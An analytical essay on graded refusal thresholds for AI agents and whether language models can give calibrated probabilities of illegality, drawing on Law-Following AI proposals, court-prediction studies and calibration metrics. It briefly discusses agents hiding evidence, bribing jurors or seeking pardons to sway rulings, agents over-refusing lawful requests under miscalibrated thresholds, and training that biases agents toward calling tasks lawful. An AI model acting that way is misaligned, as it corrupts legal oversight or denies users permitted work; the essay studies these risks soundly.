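# Can language models give the calibrated probabilities of illegality that graded refusal thresholds need?

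## The decision rule and the probability it needs

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as sending messages, running code, filling in forms or moving money. Some of the tasks people give agents are illegal, and many more might be. Several legal scholars want agents to refuse illegal tasks, but an agent can't always tell whether a task is illegal. One option is for the agent to estimate the *probability of illegality*, which is the chance that the act breaks the law given the information the agent has, and to refuse if that probability exceeds a threshold. A *fixed threshold* is the same for every act, while a *graded threshold* falls as the *gravity* of the act rises, where gravity is how much harm the act would do if it is illegal.

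Suppose a user asks an agent to copy all the listings from a website whose terms of use forbid automated copying. Whether that is illegal depends on the country, how the site guards its pages and what the listings contain. The agent puts the probability of illegality at 5%. If the listings are for second-hand bicycles and the user wants to compare prices, being wrong does little harm beyond giving the site some extra traffic and annoying its owner. A graded threshold for so mild an act might be 50%, so the agent goes ahead. Now suppose the listings are people's home addresses, which the user means to publish in searchable form. The probability would probably differ in practice, but assume it is still 5%. Being wrong could now bring strangers to the homes of people who had tried not to be found, and nobody can undo that. The threshold here might be 1%, so the agent refuses. A fixed threshold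 would treat the two requests alike, so the agent would carry out both if the threshold were 10% and refuse both if it were 2%.

The grading seems sensible, but it depends heavily on small probabilities. An agent that refuses grave acts when the probability of illegality is above 1% has to distinguish a 0.5% probability from a 3% one, and those probabilities have to match how often such acts turn out to be illegal.

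### Law-following AI and the legal risk it allows

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for agents that refuse illegal acts. O'Keefe and colleagues want an agent to be loyal to its principal, the person it acts for, but only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when doing so serves the principal. They argue for this most strongly in government work, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from being held accountable afterwards. They think the idea is practical because current models can already read statutes and cases in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate the law into code first.

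*Law-Following AI* would let an agent "run some amount of legal risk", which means sometimes taking an action that the agent judges may be illegal. The paper leaves the amount of risk to later research. Its agenda separates how an agent should decide whether an act is likely to violate the law (perhaps by predicting what a court would say) from how rigorously the agent should then comply. It says that "never" is probably the wrong answer to when an agent may do something it predicts could be unlawful, because societies rarely expect full compliance with every law, it can be hard to foresee how a law applies to a set of facts, and some disobedience is likely necessary for legal systems to evolve. The paper also treats some laws as far more important than others, such as those against murder compared with those against jaywalking, which already provides part of a graded rule.

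*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge in August 2025, which made little further progress on this point. The report repeats that an agent must be able to tell whether an action carries an "undue risk" of violating the law, and that the right degree of obedience to many laws is probably short of perfect. A graded threshold would replace "undue" with a number. The report also explains that the agent has to make most of these judgments itself, because consulting a human lawyer on every legal question would lose much of the efficiency that made the agent worth using.

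In February 2020 a contributor to an online forum had already suggested permitting only actions with a probability below 0.0001 of breaking any law, or alternatively only actions for which the expected number of broken laws is below 0.001. (The expected number is never lower than the probability, because an action that breaks three laws counts three times.) The contributor added that individual laws or groups of laws could have separate caps, which could depend on the severity of the penalties. This is an early form of graded threshold that uses the penalty as a measure of gravity. Permitting a small risk was meant to let the agent do its work, since the surest way to avoid all lawbreaking is to do nothing. The probability was that of breaking the law, whether or not anyone would catch the agent.

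Someone replying in the same discussion objected that nobody can specify in a program what breaks the law, and that if a system can learn this by training, people might as well train it to do what its users want. The first objection is out of date because models can now read statutes. The second is an argument against law-following as a goal, and anyone who accepts it doesn't need a threshold of any kind.

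O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 1*, cites that forum post as early discussion of the topic and sketches a procedure with three branches:

- If the act is clearly illegal, the agent does not do it.
- If the act may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information, without slant, to a legal adviser, human or automated. The adviser estimates the expected legal consequences, and the agent weighs them against the benefit to its principal.
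- Otherwise the agent does the act.

The middle branch is close to the rule derived below. O'Keefe specifies that the adviser estimates the probability and legal downside that would result from an idealized dispute in which everyone knew all the relevant facts. Otherwise, a clever agent could lower its expected liability by hiding evidence or corrupting the proceedings, which would not make the act any more lawful.

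Published guidance from AI developers is vaguer. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, had a flat rule at its highest level, "Comply with applicable laws" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). The rule doesn't account for how likely a breach is or how serious it would be. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the company wants models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, which would seem to include cases of doubtful legality. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and also accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Firm boundaries resemble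 a fixed rule, and accounting for consequences leaves room to weigh how serious a breach would be, but neither specifies whether a 5% chance of illegality is too high.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the top-level rules now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws. He also complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what the company wants in difficult cases. An act that is probably lawful, but grave if it isn't, is one such case.

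### Where the threshold comes from

The line between acting and refusing can be derived from two losses. Let *p* be the probability that the act is illegal. Refusing a lawful act loses *B*, the benefit to the user and others. Doing an illegal act causes harm *H*. The other two outcomes (doing a lawful act and refusing an illegal one) count as zero.

If the agent acts, the expected cost is *pH*. If it refuses, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*, because refusing is a mistake only when the act was lawful. Refusing is the cheaper choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, so the agent should refuse when

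*p* > *t*, where *t* = *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters. If both double, the threshold stays put.

| Harm if the act is illegal | Threshold *t* | How sure of lawfulness the agent must be to act |
|---|---|---|
| *H* = *B* | 50% | 50% |
| *H* = 9*B* | 10% | 90% |
| *H* = 99*B* | 1% | 99% |
| *H* = 999*B* | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The bicycle request belongs in the first row. At a 5% probability of illegality, acting has an expected loss of 0.05*B* and refusing has one of 0.95*B*. The address request belongs in the third row if its harm would be 99 times the benefit. The expected loss from refusing is still 0.95*B*, but the expected loss from acting rises to 4.95*B*.

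The formula can also be used in reverse to check a proposed cap. A cap of 0.0001 on breaking any law is right only if every breach does 9,999 times as much harm as a needless refusal, which may be true of releasing a pathogen but is not true of jaywalking. No finite harm justifies a threshold of zero, which is the arithmetic behind O'Keefe's remark that an agent built to minimize legal noncompliance would be risk-averse "to the point of being useless".

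If the benefit is 99 times the harm, *t* is 99%, and the agent should go ahead with acts that are almost certainly illegal. O'Keefe's first branch prevents this by forbidding clearly illegal acts whatever the benefit. Anyone who uses the formula for an agent meant to follow the law will want a similar ceiling on *t*, because weighing benefit against harm does not provide one.

The derivation simplifies in other ways too. Lawful acts can do harm, and so can refusing an illegal act (the user may do it more clumsily by hand). This is easy to account for by making *B* the extra loss from refusing rather than acting when the act is lawful, and *H* the extra loss from acting rather than refusing when it is illegal. Setting *H* is harder, because it is a single figure and "illegal" covers everything from acts punished by a small fine to serious crimes. The right figure is the average harm across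 the ways the act might turn out to be illegal, and somebody has to estimate it. They also have to decide whose harm counts. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed preventing serious harm to users or others as one goal and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as another. A developer who includes harm to the company in *H* will set lower thresholds than one who leaves it out.

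The formula also treats each act separately. An agent that performs a thousand acts a day, each with a 0.1% chance of being illegal, should expect to break the law about once a day even if every decision was correct. Because the formula compares averages, it gives no extra weight to disasters. It also allows only two choices, while a real system often has a third, *escalation*, which means passing the case to a human such as a lawyer.

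### What it takes for the probability to be good

So far we have taken *p* as given, but a model's estimates of it can be wrong in several ways, and the usual measures detect some of these errors better than others. To illustrate, we use twenty invented acts in two batches of ten, with one illegal act in the first batch and seven in the second. Each of five imaginary models gives every act in a batch the same probability of illegality.

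| Model | First ten acts (1 illegal) | Second ten acts (7 illegal) | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 70% | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| Overconfident | 1% | 95% | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Underconfident | 30% | 55% | 0.175 | 0.181 | 0.81 |
| Biased low | 2% | 35% | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.81 |
| Constant | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the acts given a 10% probability of illegality proves illegal. The first model is calibrated. The second shows *overconfidence*, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and the third *underconfidence*, with probabilities too close to one half. The fourth has a *directional bias*, with probabilities of illegality that are too low across the range, though a bias can also make them too high. Overconfidence makes a refusal rule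 too permissive about acts that look lawful and too strict about acts that look illegal, while a downward bias makes it too permissive about both.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures this mismatch. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of forecasts, weighted by group size. The overconfident model's gaps are 9 and 25 percentage points, so with groups of equal size its ECE is 17 points.

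The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for illegal and 0 for legal. Lower scores are better. In the calibrated model's first batch, the nine lawful acts contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the illegal one contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a mean of 0.09. The second batch has a mean of 0.21, and the mean over both batches is 0.15. Even the calibrated model scores above zero, because it cannot distinguish the illegal act in the first batch from the nine lawful ones.

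*Discrimination* is how well the probabilities rank illegal acts above legal ones, regardless of scale. The table measures it as the chance that a randomly picked illegal act has a higher probability than a randomly picked legal one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first four models all score 0.81 because they all rank the second batch above the first and differ only in the probabilities they assign. Someone who knows how those probabilities are distorted can correct them without the model learning more law.

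The constant model has the opposite problem. It returns 40% for every act, which is the *base rate*, the share of acts in this stream of requests that are illegal (eight of twenty). Its calibration is therefore perfect and its ECE is zero, lower than that of three models whose probabilities are much more informative. But it cannot separate illegal acts from lawful ones. Where *H* = *B* and the threshold is 50%, it allows all twenty acts, and the eight illegal ones produce a loss of 8*B*. The calibrated model allows the first ten and refuses the rest, so one illegal act is allowed and three lawful ones are refused, for a loss of 4*B*. Where *H* = 4*B* and the threshold is 20%, the constant model refuses everything and the loss is 12*B*, compared with 7*B* for the calibrated model.

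Under a graded threshold, the constant model's failure might escape notice, because the agent's refusals would still look principled, with grave acts refused and mild ones performed. But with *p* stuck at 40%, the agent refuses whenever *H* is more than one and a half times *B*, however likely or unlikely the act is to be illegal.

The Brier score does penalize the constant model, which has the worst score in the table. But neither measure is much help with very small probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 0.1% to a large group of acts of which 1% are illegal. Its estimate is too low by a factor of ten, and for any threshold between 0.1% and 1%, the agent does the act when it should refuse. Yet this error adds at most 0.009 to the ECE and less than 0.0001 to the Brier score. A model could therefore have excellent scores on both measures and still be unfit for the bottom rows of the threshold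 table.

### "90% sure" and "90% likely to be illegal"

Researchers often measure a model's confidence that its answer is correct, which is slightly different from the probability of illegality. The two are the same only when the model answers "illegal". When it answers "legal", 90% confidence means a 10% probability of illegality, and a system that compared the 90% with the refusal threshold would refuse many harmless requests.

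For a yes-or-no question the conversion is simple. Let *c* be the confidence in the answer:

- If the answer is "illegal", *p* = *c*.
- If the answer is "legal", *p* = 1 − *c*.

The conversion works because there are only two possible answers, so any probability not assigned to one belongs to the other. With a third answer such as "it depends", the conversion fails, because 90% confidence in one answer doesn't determine how the remaining 10% divides between the other two.

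A graded threshold often requires more than 90% confidence that an act is lawful. An agent with 90% confidence should still refuse if the harm *H* would be 99 times the benefit *B*. If a model's confidence in "legal" never rises above 95%, its probability of illegality never falls below 5%, and the agent will refuse every act with *H* greater than 19*B*, including acts that any lawyer would call legal.

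A model's probabilities of illegality can also be miscalibrated when its confidence in its answers appears perfectly calibrated. A model might assign a 90% probability of illegality to a hundred acts, 80 of which are illegal, and 10% to another hundred, none of which are. Its probabilities are ten points too high in both groups. But it is 90% confident in all two hundred answers. It answers "illegal" in the first group and is right 80 times, and "legal" in the second and is right 100 times. Its accuracy is therefore also 90%, and its ECE is zero because overconfidence in the first group cancels underconfidence in the second. With the threshold at 5%, the agent would refuse all hundred lawful acts in the second group, and the published calibration figure would not reveal the problem. Most calibration studies of language models report ECE on confidence, so anyone choosing a refusal threshold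 also needs the results split by answer.

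## What the probability refers to, and how far court rulings can be predicted

To check whether one in ten of the acts that a model rates 10% likely to be illegal are illegal, researchers need to know which acts broke the law. We could stipulate this for twenty invented acts, but it is rarely known for real ones. Suppose an agent puts the probability that copying home addresses from a website is illegal at 5%, and then copies them. If nobody sues, no court will rule on the copying, and researchers will have nothing to compare the 5% with.

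A probability of illegality could refer to the model's own reading of the law, what a court would hold, or the judgment of a panel of lawyers. These can disagree about the same act, so a model that is well calibrated against one may be badly calibrated against another.

### Choosing an outcome to score against

Suppose the agent studies the statutes and cases and concludes, with 95% confidence, that copying the addresses is lawful. If the agent's own reading is the standard, the only way to score the 95% is to have the agent think again, perhaps for longer, and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. An agent that does so 95 times in 100 is consistent but may still be wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues have a different worry, that an agent relying on its own judgment might reach radically unorthodox legal conclusions, and that a readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the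 legal order. They also want a way to distinguish a good-faith effort to follow the law from a rationalization, which is hard if the agent alone decides what the law requires.

O'Keefe et al. (2025) find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would likely decide. That ties the agent to an existing human authority whose job includes settling controversial or unclear questions of law. The idea goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 described a legal duty as a prediction of what courts will do to a person who acts in a certain way. Many legal theorists reject this as an account of what law is. In a footnote to the published article, O'Keefe et al. reply that even if the prediction theory is wrong about the nature of law, people may still be justified in using it to decide how to act when the law is uncertain. Court prediction also suits our purposes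 because courts issue dated rulings that anyone can compare with a forecast.

But many legal questions never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of rules that bind the executive branch, many of which are unlikely ever to come before a judge. This matters a lot for their proposal, because government is where they most want agents to follow the law. The probability could still refer to what a court would hold if it heard the question, but there would be no ruling to score it against.

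A second difficulty is that a capable agent might influence the ruling it is predicting, for example by bribing a juror or persuading a president to issue a pardon. O'Keefe's idealized dispute, described earlier, excludes such influence. The later article adds a comparison with American federal courts, which sometimes have to apply state law. When the state's own decisions leave the answer unclear, the federal judge makes an "Erie guess" (named after a 1938 Supreme Court case) about how the state's highest court would rule. A judge who based that guess on knowing that one of the state's justices takes bribes would be acting improperly, and O'Keefe and colleagues want similar constraints on an agent's predictions.

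The comparison also suggests which court to predict. A trial judge and a supreme court may well treat the same act differently, so a probability of illegality is ambiguous unless we know which court it refers to.

Whether an agent may take account of judges' known opinions is less clear than the bribery case. *Predicated Predictions* (Clerkin, 2021) describes a federal trial court in Iowa that declined to apply a state statute in 1976, because justices who by then made up the majority of the Iowa Supreme Court had earlier called the statute unconstitutional or unwise. A federal appeals court disagreed and applied the statute, but the Iowa Supreme Court held it unconstitutional four years after the trial court's decision. The justices' opinions predicted the outcome well, but an agent that relies on such information will find the same act more or less "illegal" depending on who is on the bench.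 A reasonable compromise might be to average over the judges who could hear the case.

Erie guesses also show how long it can take to score a legal prediction. Clerkin collected 97 cases in which a federal court predicted that a state's highest court would depart from its own precedent. When the state court later ruled on the question, it took about eight years on average, whether or not it agreed with the prediction. Some predictions will never be tested, including one about a Kentucky statute that the legislature repealed three years later. These were unusual questions, and courts probably resolve more routine ones faster. But a model will be out of use by the time a developer has waited eight years to score it.

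Even a later ruling may not show whether a prediction was good. Clerkin describes predictions as "verified" or "rejected" rather than correct or incorrect, because the law may have changed in the meantime. In 1973 a federal court in Ohio predicted that a railroad could no longer defeat certain claims over crossing accidents by arguing that the victim had been careless. Ten years later the state's highest court abandoned that defense altogether, so the prediction counts as verified. But the state court did so because of a new statute, and nobody knows how it would have ruled in 1973.

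A panel of lawyers is much faster. It can consider any act, including small everyday ones that no one would sue over, and researchers can give it exactly the facts that the agent had. But it supplies opinions rather than rulings, and the way researchers collect those opinions affects a model's score. Suppose each of five lawyers thinks there is a 55% chance that a court would find an act illegal. If each has to answer yes or no, the panel votes 5–0 for "illegal", and a model that gave 55% looks badly underconfident even though it agrees exactly with every lawyer. Asking the lawyers for probabilities avoids this problem, but those probabilities are also forecasts and may be miscalibrated.

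The most workable option is probably to define the probability of illegality as the chance that a well-informed, uncorrupted court would hold the act illegal, and to ask panels to estimate that chance where no ruling exists. Developers could then test the panels on questions that courts have recently decided, using rulings the panel members haven't read about.

### When the law has no settled answer

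The law on a question may be hard to work out, or, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, it may be indeterminate, meaning that statutes and past decisions don't settle the question either way. Suppose a new law bans "unreasonable" collection of personal data, and no court has yet considered whether this covers addresses that were already public. An agent gives a 60% probability that copying them is illegal. If the law already settles the question, the 60% reflects the agent's ignorance of the answer, but otherwise there is no answer yet.

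In that case, if the standard is the correct reading of the law, there is no true answer to check the 60% against. It can still be calibrated as a prediction of rulings, because calibration requires only that outcomes eventually arrive, not that they be fixed in advance. A weather forecaster can give a 60% chance of rain without knowing whether tomorrow's weather is already determined. Similarly, the agent is calibrated if courts find illegality in 60 of every 100 questions to which it gave 60%, whether or not the law already contained an answer to each.

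Legal indeterminacy limits what more research can achieve. If a legal question has an answer, the forecast should usually move towards 0% or 100% as the agent keeps reading. If it has none, the best forecast may stay near 60% however much the agent reads, and a model that stays there isn't underconfident. A model that reaches 98% in such a case is overconfident, even if each step of its legal argument is respectable, because lawyers can often write a respectable argument for the other side too.

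The worst case is a legal question that has no determinate answer and that no court will ever hear. The probability then summarizes, at most, how informed lawyers would split on it. A developer could still use the probability in a refusal rule, but should describe it as a measure of disagreement, because there is no frequency of illegality for it to match.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about law

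An agent may be unsure whether an act is illegal because it doesn't know what the law requires, or because it doesn't know enough about the situation. Suppose a user asks for the addresses without mentioning whether the pages are open to everyone or behind a login. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance of a login. If there is one, it gives a 60% probability that the copying is illegal, and if there isn't, 2%. The overall probability of illegality is

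0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.194.

Most of that 19.4% depends on a fact the agent could check by opening the website. After checking, the agent will put the probability at either 60% or 2%, so it will never have to act on the 19.4% estimate.

The loss formula from the previous section shows how much checking helps. Let the harm *H* be nine times the benefit *B*, which puts the threshold at 10%. An agent that doesn't check will refuse, and its expected loss is 0.806*B* because the act is probably lawful. An agent that checks will go ahead if there is no login and refuse if there is one. Its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.02 × 9*B* + 0.3 × 0.4*B* = 0.246*B*, less than a third as much. If instead *H* = *B* and the threshold is 50%, the agent that doesn't check will go ahead, at an expected loss of 0.194*B*, and checking reduces this to 0.134*B*. Checking therefore helps in both cases, but far more when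 the potential harm is greater.

Suppose instead that the agent already knows the pages are open, and the 19.4% comes entirely from disagreement among courts. Looking at the website again won't help. The agent could read more cases or ask a lawyer, but if the courts really are divided, that may not change the number much. The refusal rule treats the two situations the same way because it uses only the total probability. If the agent reports its uncertainty about the facts separately from its uncertainty about the law, the user may be able to supply the missing fact.

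The factual and legal estimates can also be miscalibrated separately. If only 10% of such websites have a login, the agent's total probability will be wrong even if its legal estimates are perfect. The total should be 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078, which is below the 10% threshold, so the agent would be refusing an act it should do. Researchers can test the factual estimate by looking at websites, but they need a court or a panel to test the legal estimates.

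Tests of legal prediction often cover only the legal part. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) complain in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* that many studies forecast rulings from information available only with the decision, such as the facts as the court found them. Benchmark tests on legal questions, which a later section covers, also tend to state the facts in full. Good calibration in such a test is evidence about the 60% and the 2%, but not about the 30%.

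Actual rulings have the opposite problem, because they reflect doubts about the facts that the agent should ignore. A person who bypassed a login may win in court because the website's owner can't prove it. The idealized court in our definition would know the facts, so real judgments will sometimes record an illegal act as lawful.

### How well trained systems and language models predict rulings

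Lera and colleagues have the broadest evidence on ordinary lawsuits. They sampled 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts across 12 US states. A language model extracted information, such as the area of law and the relief sought, from each of the 835,190 filings and orders in these cases, but decision trees, a standard statistical method for tables of data, made the forecasts. The researchers trained the trees on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested them on the latest 20%. At each filing, the trees used only what was then on the record to estimate the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement.

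The outcome to which the trees gave the highest probability was the right one for 61% of the test documents, while always guessing "settlement" would have been right for 45%. These figures count documents, so a case with fifty filings counts fifty times. Forecasts that gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90% were right for 97% of documents, and those that gave a plaintiff loss more than 90% were right for 95%. Only about one document in twenty got such a confident forecast, and in the middle of the probability range about half the forecasts were right.

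The confident forecasts were encouragingly reliable, but an error rate of 3–5% among the clearest twentieth of documents is still too high for a 1% threshold.

The outcomes also don't always establish whether the defendant broke the law, which is what a refusal rule depends on. Plaintiff losses in these data include dismissals on procedural grounds, which may leave that question open, and settlements that appear in the court's records only as dismissals. About a third of the cases ended in a recorded settlement, which normally involves no finding either way. Treating "plaintiff wins" as "illegal" and every other outcome as "legal" would therefore give a probability of illegality that is too low.

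Lera and colleagues found that disputes over business, intellectual property and property were the hardest to predict, and tort cases (claims for injuries and other civil wrongs) the easiest. Adding details about the facts, similar earlier cases, the judge and the law firms improved predictions for cases that were already fairly clear but did almost nothing for the hardest ones. Forecasts also did not become more certain as a case went on, once the researchers allowed for how long the case would last. This pattern could arise because the law is indeterminate in the hardest cases or because the decisive evidence never entered the public record, and the researchers say that their data can't distinguish the two explanations. Information about judges and law firms added little overall, so an agent that ignored who the judge was would probably lose little accuracy in ordinary civil cases.

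The US Supreme Court is different because the same nine justices hear every case, so researchers can study each one's habits. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms to predict whether each justice would vote to reverse or affirm the lower court. The resulting system is a trained predictor rather than a chatbot answering a legal question. Its inputs came from the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the oral argument. Stiglitz tested it on the 56 cases of the term that began in October 2024, none of which were in the training data.

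| Forecaster, October Term 2024 | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned model | 74% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Human crowd on a prediction website | 81% | 76% |

The sample was only 56 cases, and the model got just five more of them right than the rule "always reverse" would have. It also identified only seven of the fifteen cases in which the Court affirmed. When Stiglitz retrained the model without information from the oral argument, it predicted case outcomes slightly less accurately than always guessing "reverse". An agent considering an act has no oral argument, brief or lower court decision to use, so it must make its prediction much earlier and with much less information than any of the forecasters in the table.

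Stiglitz also measured calibration, which earlier Supreme Court forecasters had apparently not reported. For votes, the model's expected calibration error was 0.058 and its Brier score was 0.17. Stiglitz compares that Brier score with 0.35 for a forecaster that is always certain of reversal, which is a very weak baseline. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, matching the actual share, would have scored about 0.23. The model's forecasts were therefore informative, though less so than Stiglitz's comparison suggests. Its case forecasts averaged about 65% and few were close to 0 or 100%, so they offer no evidence about whether a 1% forecast would be calibrated.

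The model did worst on criminal procedure, where it got six cases out of ten right, and better on judicial power, where it got eleven out of twelve. Stiglitz suggests that the unpredictable areas might be ones where the law has what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an "open texture", meaning that the rules don't determine the result. Stiglitz also suggests that the model may know less about some subjects, or that criminal defendants may pursue long-shot arguments because their freedom is at stake. Criminal procedure mostly concerns how the police and courts must behave, so these results don't imply that it is hard to predict what counts as a crime.

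The closest evidence to what an agent would do comes from asking general-purpose language models directly, without training them on the Court's votes. Stiglitz cites a study by Haim and colleagues (2026) in which such models correctly predicted 76% to 82% of cases in the 2023 term, slightly below the human crowd. The Court finished that term in mid-2024, so a model trained later might have read about some of the decisions.

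Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, avoided most of that risk by testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on the 2025 term, whose rulings came after all four models were released. The test covered every argued case that the Court decided on the merits. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically charged cases that the Court later resolved on narrow, technical grounds.

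Newer models may do better. But the finding is a reason to interpret accuracy cautiously, because a model can predict many votes correctly by knowing the justices' politics and very little law. Knowing their politics won't help an agent decide whether a user may legally copy a website. An agent might also repeat the models' mistake with requests on controversial subjects, by expecting a sweeping ruling where a court would decide on a technicality.

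### How well calibrated lawyers are

Lawyers are the obvious comparison for these systems, and would also make up the panels. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 attorneys across the United States to name their minimum goal in a case set for trial and estimate their chance of achieving it, then compared the estimates with the outcomes. According to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, attorneys who were 86–100% confident achieved their goals only 70% of the time.

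If we take 93%, the middle of that range, as typical, these lawyers expected to fail about 7% of the time but failed 30% of the time. An agent equally overconfident about lawfulness would assign a 7% probability of illegality to acts that are illegal 30% of the time.

The comparison is imperfect because the lawyers were predicting the outcomes of their own cases, measured against goals they had set for themselves. Spamann (2024) describes the study as showing that lawyers' predictions lean towards the side they work for. Some of this lean could come from lawyers choosing clients whose cases they already believe in, but either way, a panel member with no client has less reason to lean. An agent falls between the two because it has no fee at stake but is trying to complete a task for its user. Training that rewards completed tasks could produce a similar lean towards finding those tasks lawful.

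Settlement decisions are another sign of poor forecasting. Lera and colleagues cite Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) and the Goodman-Delahunty study as evidence that parties who reject a settlement offer frequently do worse at trial. If so, many of these parties probably misjudged their chances, although a single bad result doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since a party can make a sensible bet and lose.

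Experts without a stake in the case have not always done much better. Stiglitz recounts a contest that Ruger and colleagues held for the Supreme Court's 2002 term, in which 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers each forecast only cases in their own field. Individual experts were right about 59% of case outcomes, and taking a vote among the experts on each case raised that to 66%. A simple algorithm using six facts about each case got 75%. The human crowd in the table above did better than these experts, but its members could see the oral argument and wait until just before the decision to forecast. The experts' results are a reason to use several lawyers per question, and to check their answers against real rulings before using them to grade a model.

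### Why court cases differ from everyday requests

A model that is well calibrated on court cases may still be badly calibrated on the requests people make of an agent, because disputes that end in a ruling are not typical of human conduct. Most acts are so plainly lawful that nobody complains, and many of the disputes that do arise are settled. Lera and colleagues summarize a model by Priest and Klein (1984), in which a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ enough to outweigh what they would save by settling. That happens most easily when the result is uncertain, so the cases that go to trial should tend to be close ones.

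Stiglitz found roughly this pattern at the Supreme Court. The predicted chances of reversal were concentrated a little above 50%, and few cases had a near-certain outcome for either side. The average was probably above one half because the Court chooses its own cases and tends to choose ones in which it suspects the lower court was wrong.

Lower courts hear a broader mix of easy and hard cases. Lera and colleagues found that the clearest cases in their sample settled less often than moderately uncertain ones. They suggest that many defendants facing near-certain defeat don't contest the claim, so a court enters judgment against them. Court records therefore contain many easy cases too, but only ones that someone thought worth filing.

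For example, suppose 1,000 agents copy listings from websites in much the same way. Twenty site owners sue, and courts find the copying illegal in eight cases. Ten other agents also broke the law, but nobody noticed. A model trained on the rulings will give this kind of copying a 40% probability of being illegal, and will be perfectly calibrated on similar court cases. The true frequency across all 1,000 agents is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. An agent that used the model's estimate with a 10% refusal threshold would refuse all 1,000 requests, 982 of which were lawful.

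The error can also go the other way. Suppose 100 people log in to a former partner's email account and 95 of them break the law by doing so. Most of those who are caught settle or plead guilty. Ten contest the case because they have an arguable defense, such as a shared password, and five of them win. An estimate based on the contested rulings would put the probability of illegality at 50%, although the act is illegal 95% of the time.

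Developers can correct a model's probabilities for a different base rate if they know it. In the website example, they would need to know how many of the 980 agents that nobody sued had broken the law. No court will rule on those agents, so someone would have to pay lawyers to judge a sample of them.

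## Ways of getting a probability from a language model

Developers have five common ways to get a probability of illegality from a language model, and these can give different numbers for the same act. This section compares them on one fixed version of the address request. The website's pages are open to everyone, its terms forbid automated copying, and the user wants the addresses in a searchable list. The model has to estimate the probability that a well-informed, uncorrupted court would hold the copying illegal. The harm would be 99 times the benefit, so the agent should refuse if the probability is above 1%. The probability that each method gives in this example is invented.

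### Five methods applied to one request

The simplest method is to describe the request in a prompt and ask the model for the probability of illegality from 0 to 100. The model then writes a number, such as "5". Researchers call this *verbalized confidence*. It works with any model that accepts text and needs only one answer. But the model generates the number in the same way as any other text, and nothing in the procedure makes the number match how often such acts are illegal.

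The second method uses the model's token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before choosing each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The developer ends the prompt with "Is this illegal? Answer yes or no" and reads the probabilities of the two words. Suppose "Yes" gets 3%, "No" gets 94%, and the rest goes to words like "It". The probability of illegality is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.94) = 3.1%. In a variant called P(True), the model first answers "No", and a second prompt asks whether that answer is true. If "True" gets 88% and "False" 12%, the probability of illegality is 12%.

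Reading token probabilities takes little compute because the model writes at most a word or two, but not every provider allows it. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial providers often restrict access to these probabilities. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) points out that OpenAI's interface returns only the top 20 tokens at each position, out of more than 200,000. "Yes" and "No" will usually both be among them, but a "Yes" with a very small probability might not be, and a 1% threshold depends on small probabilities. The method also works badly after a model has written out its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the copying is lawful", the model is almost certain to answer "No" next, however doubtful the argument was.

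Sampling avoids the access problem. The developer asks the question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and counts the answers. If all 20 runs say "No", the estimate is 0%. But a model that says "Yes" 5% of the time would produce 20 straight "No" answers in 36% of tests. The developer needs about 300 runs without a "Yes" to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, and has to pay for all of them.

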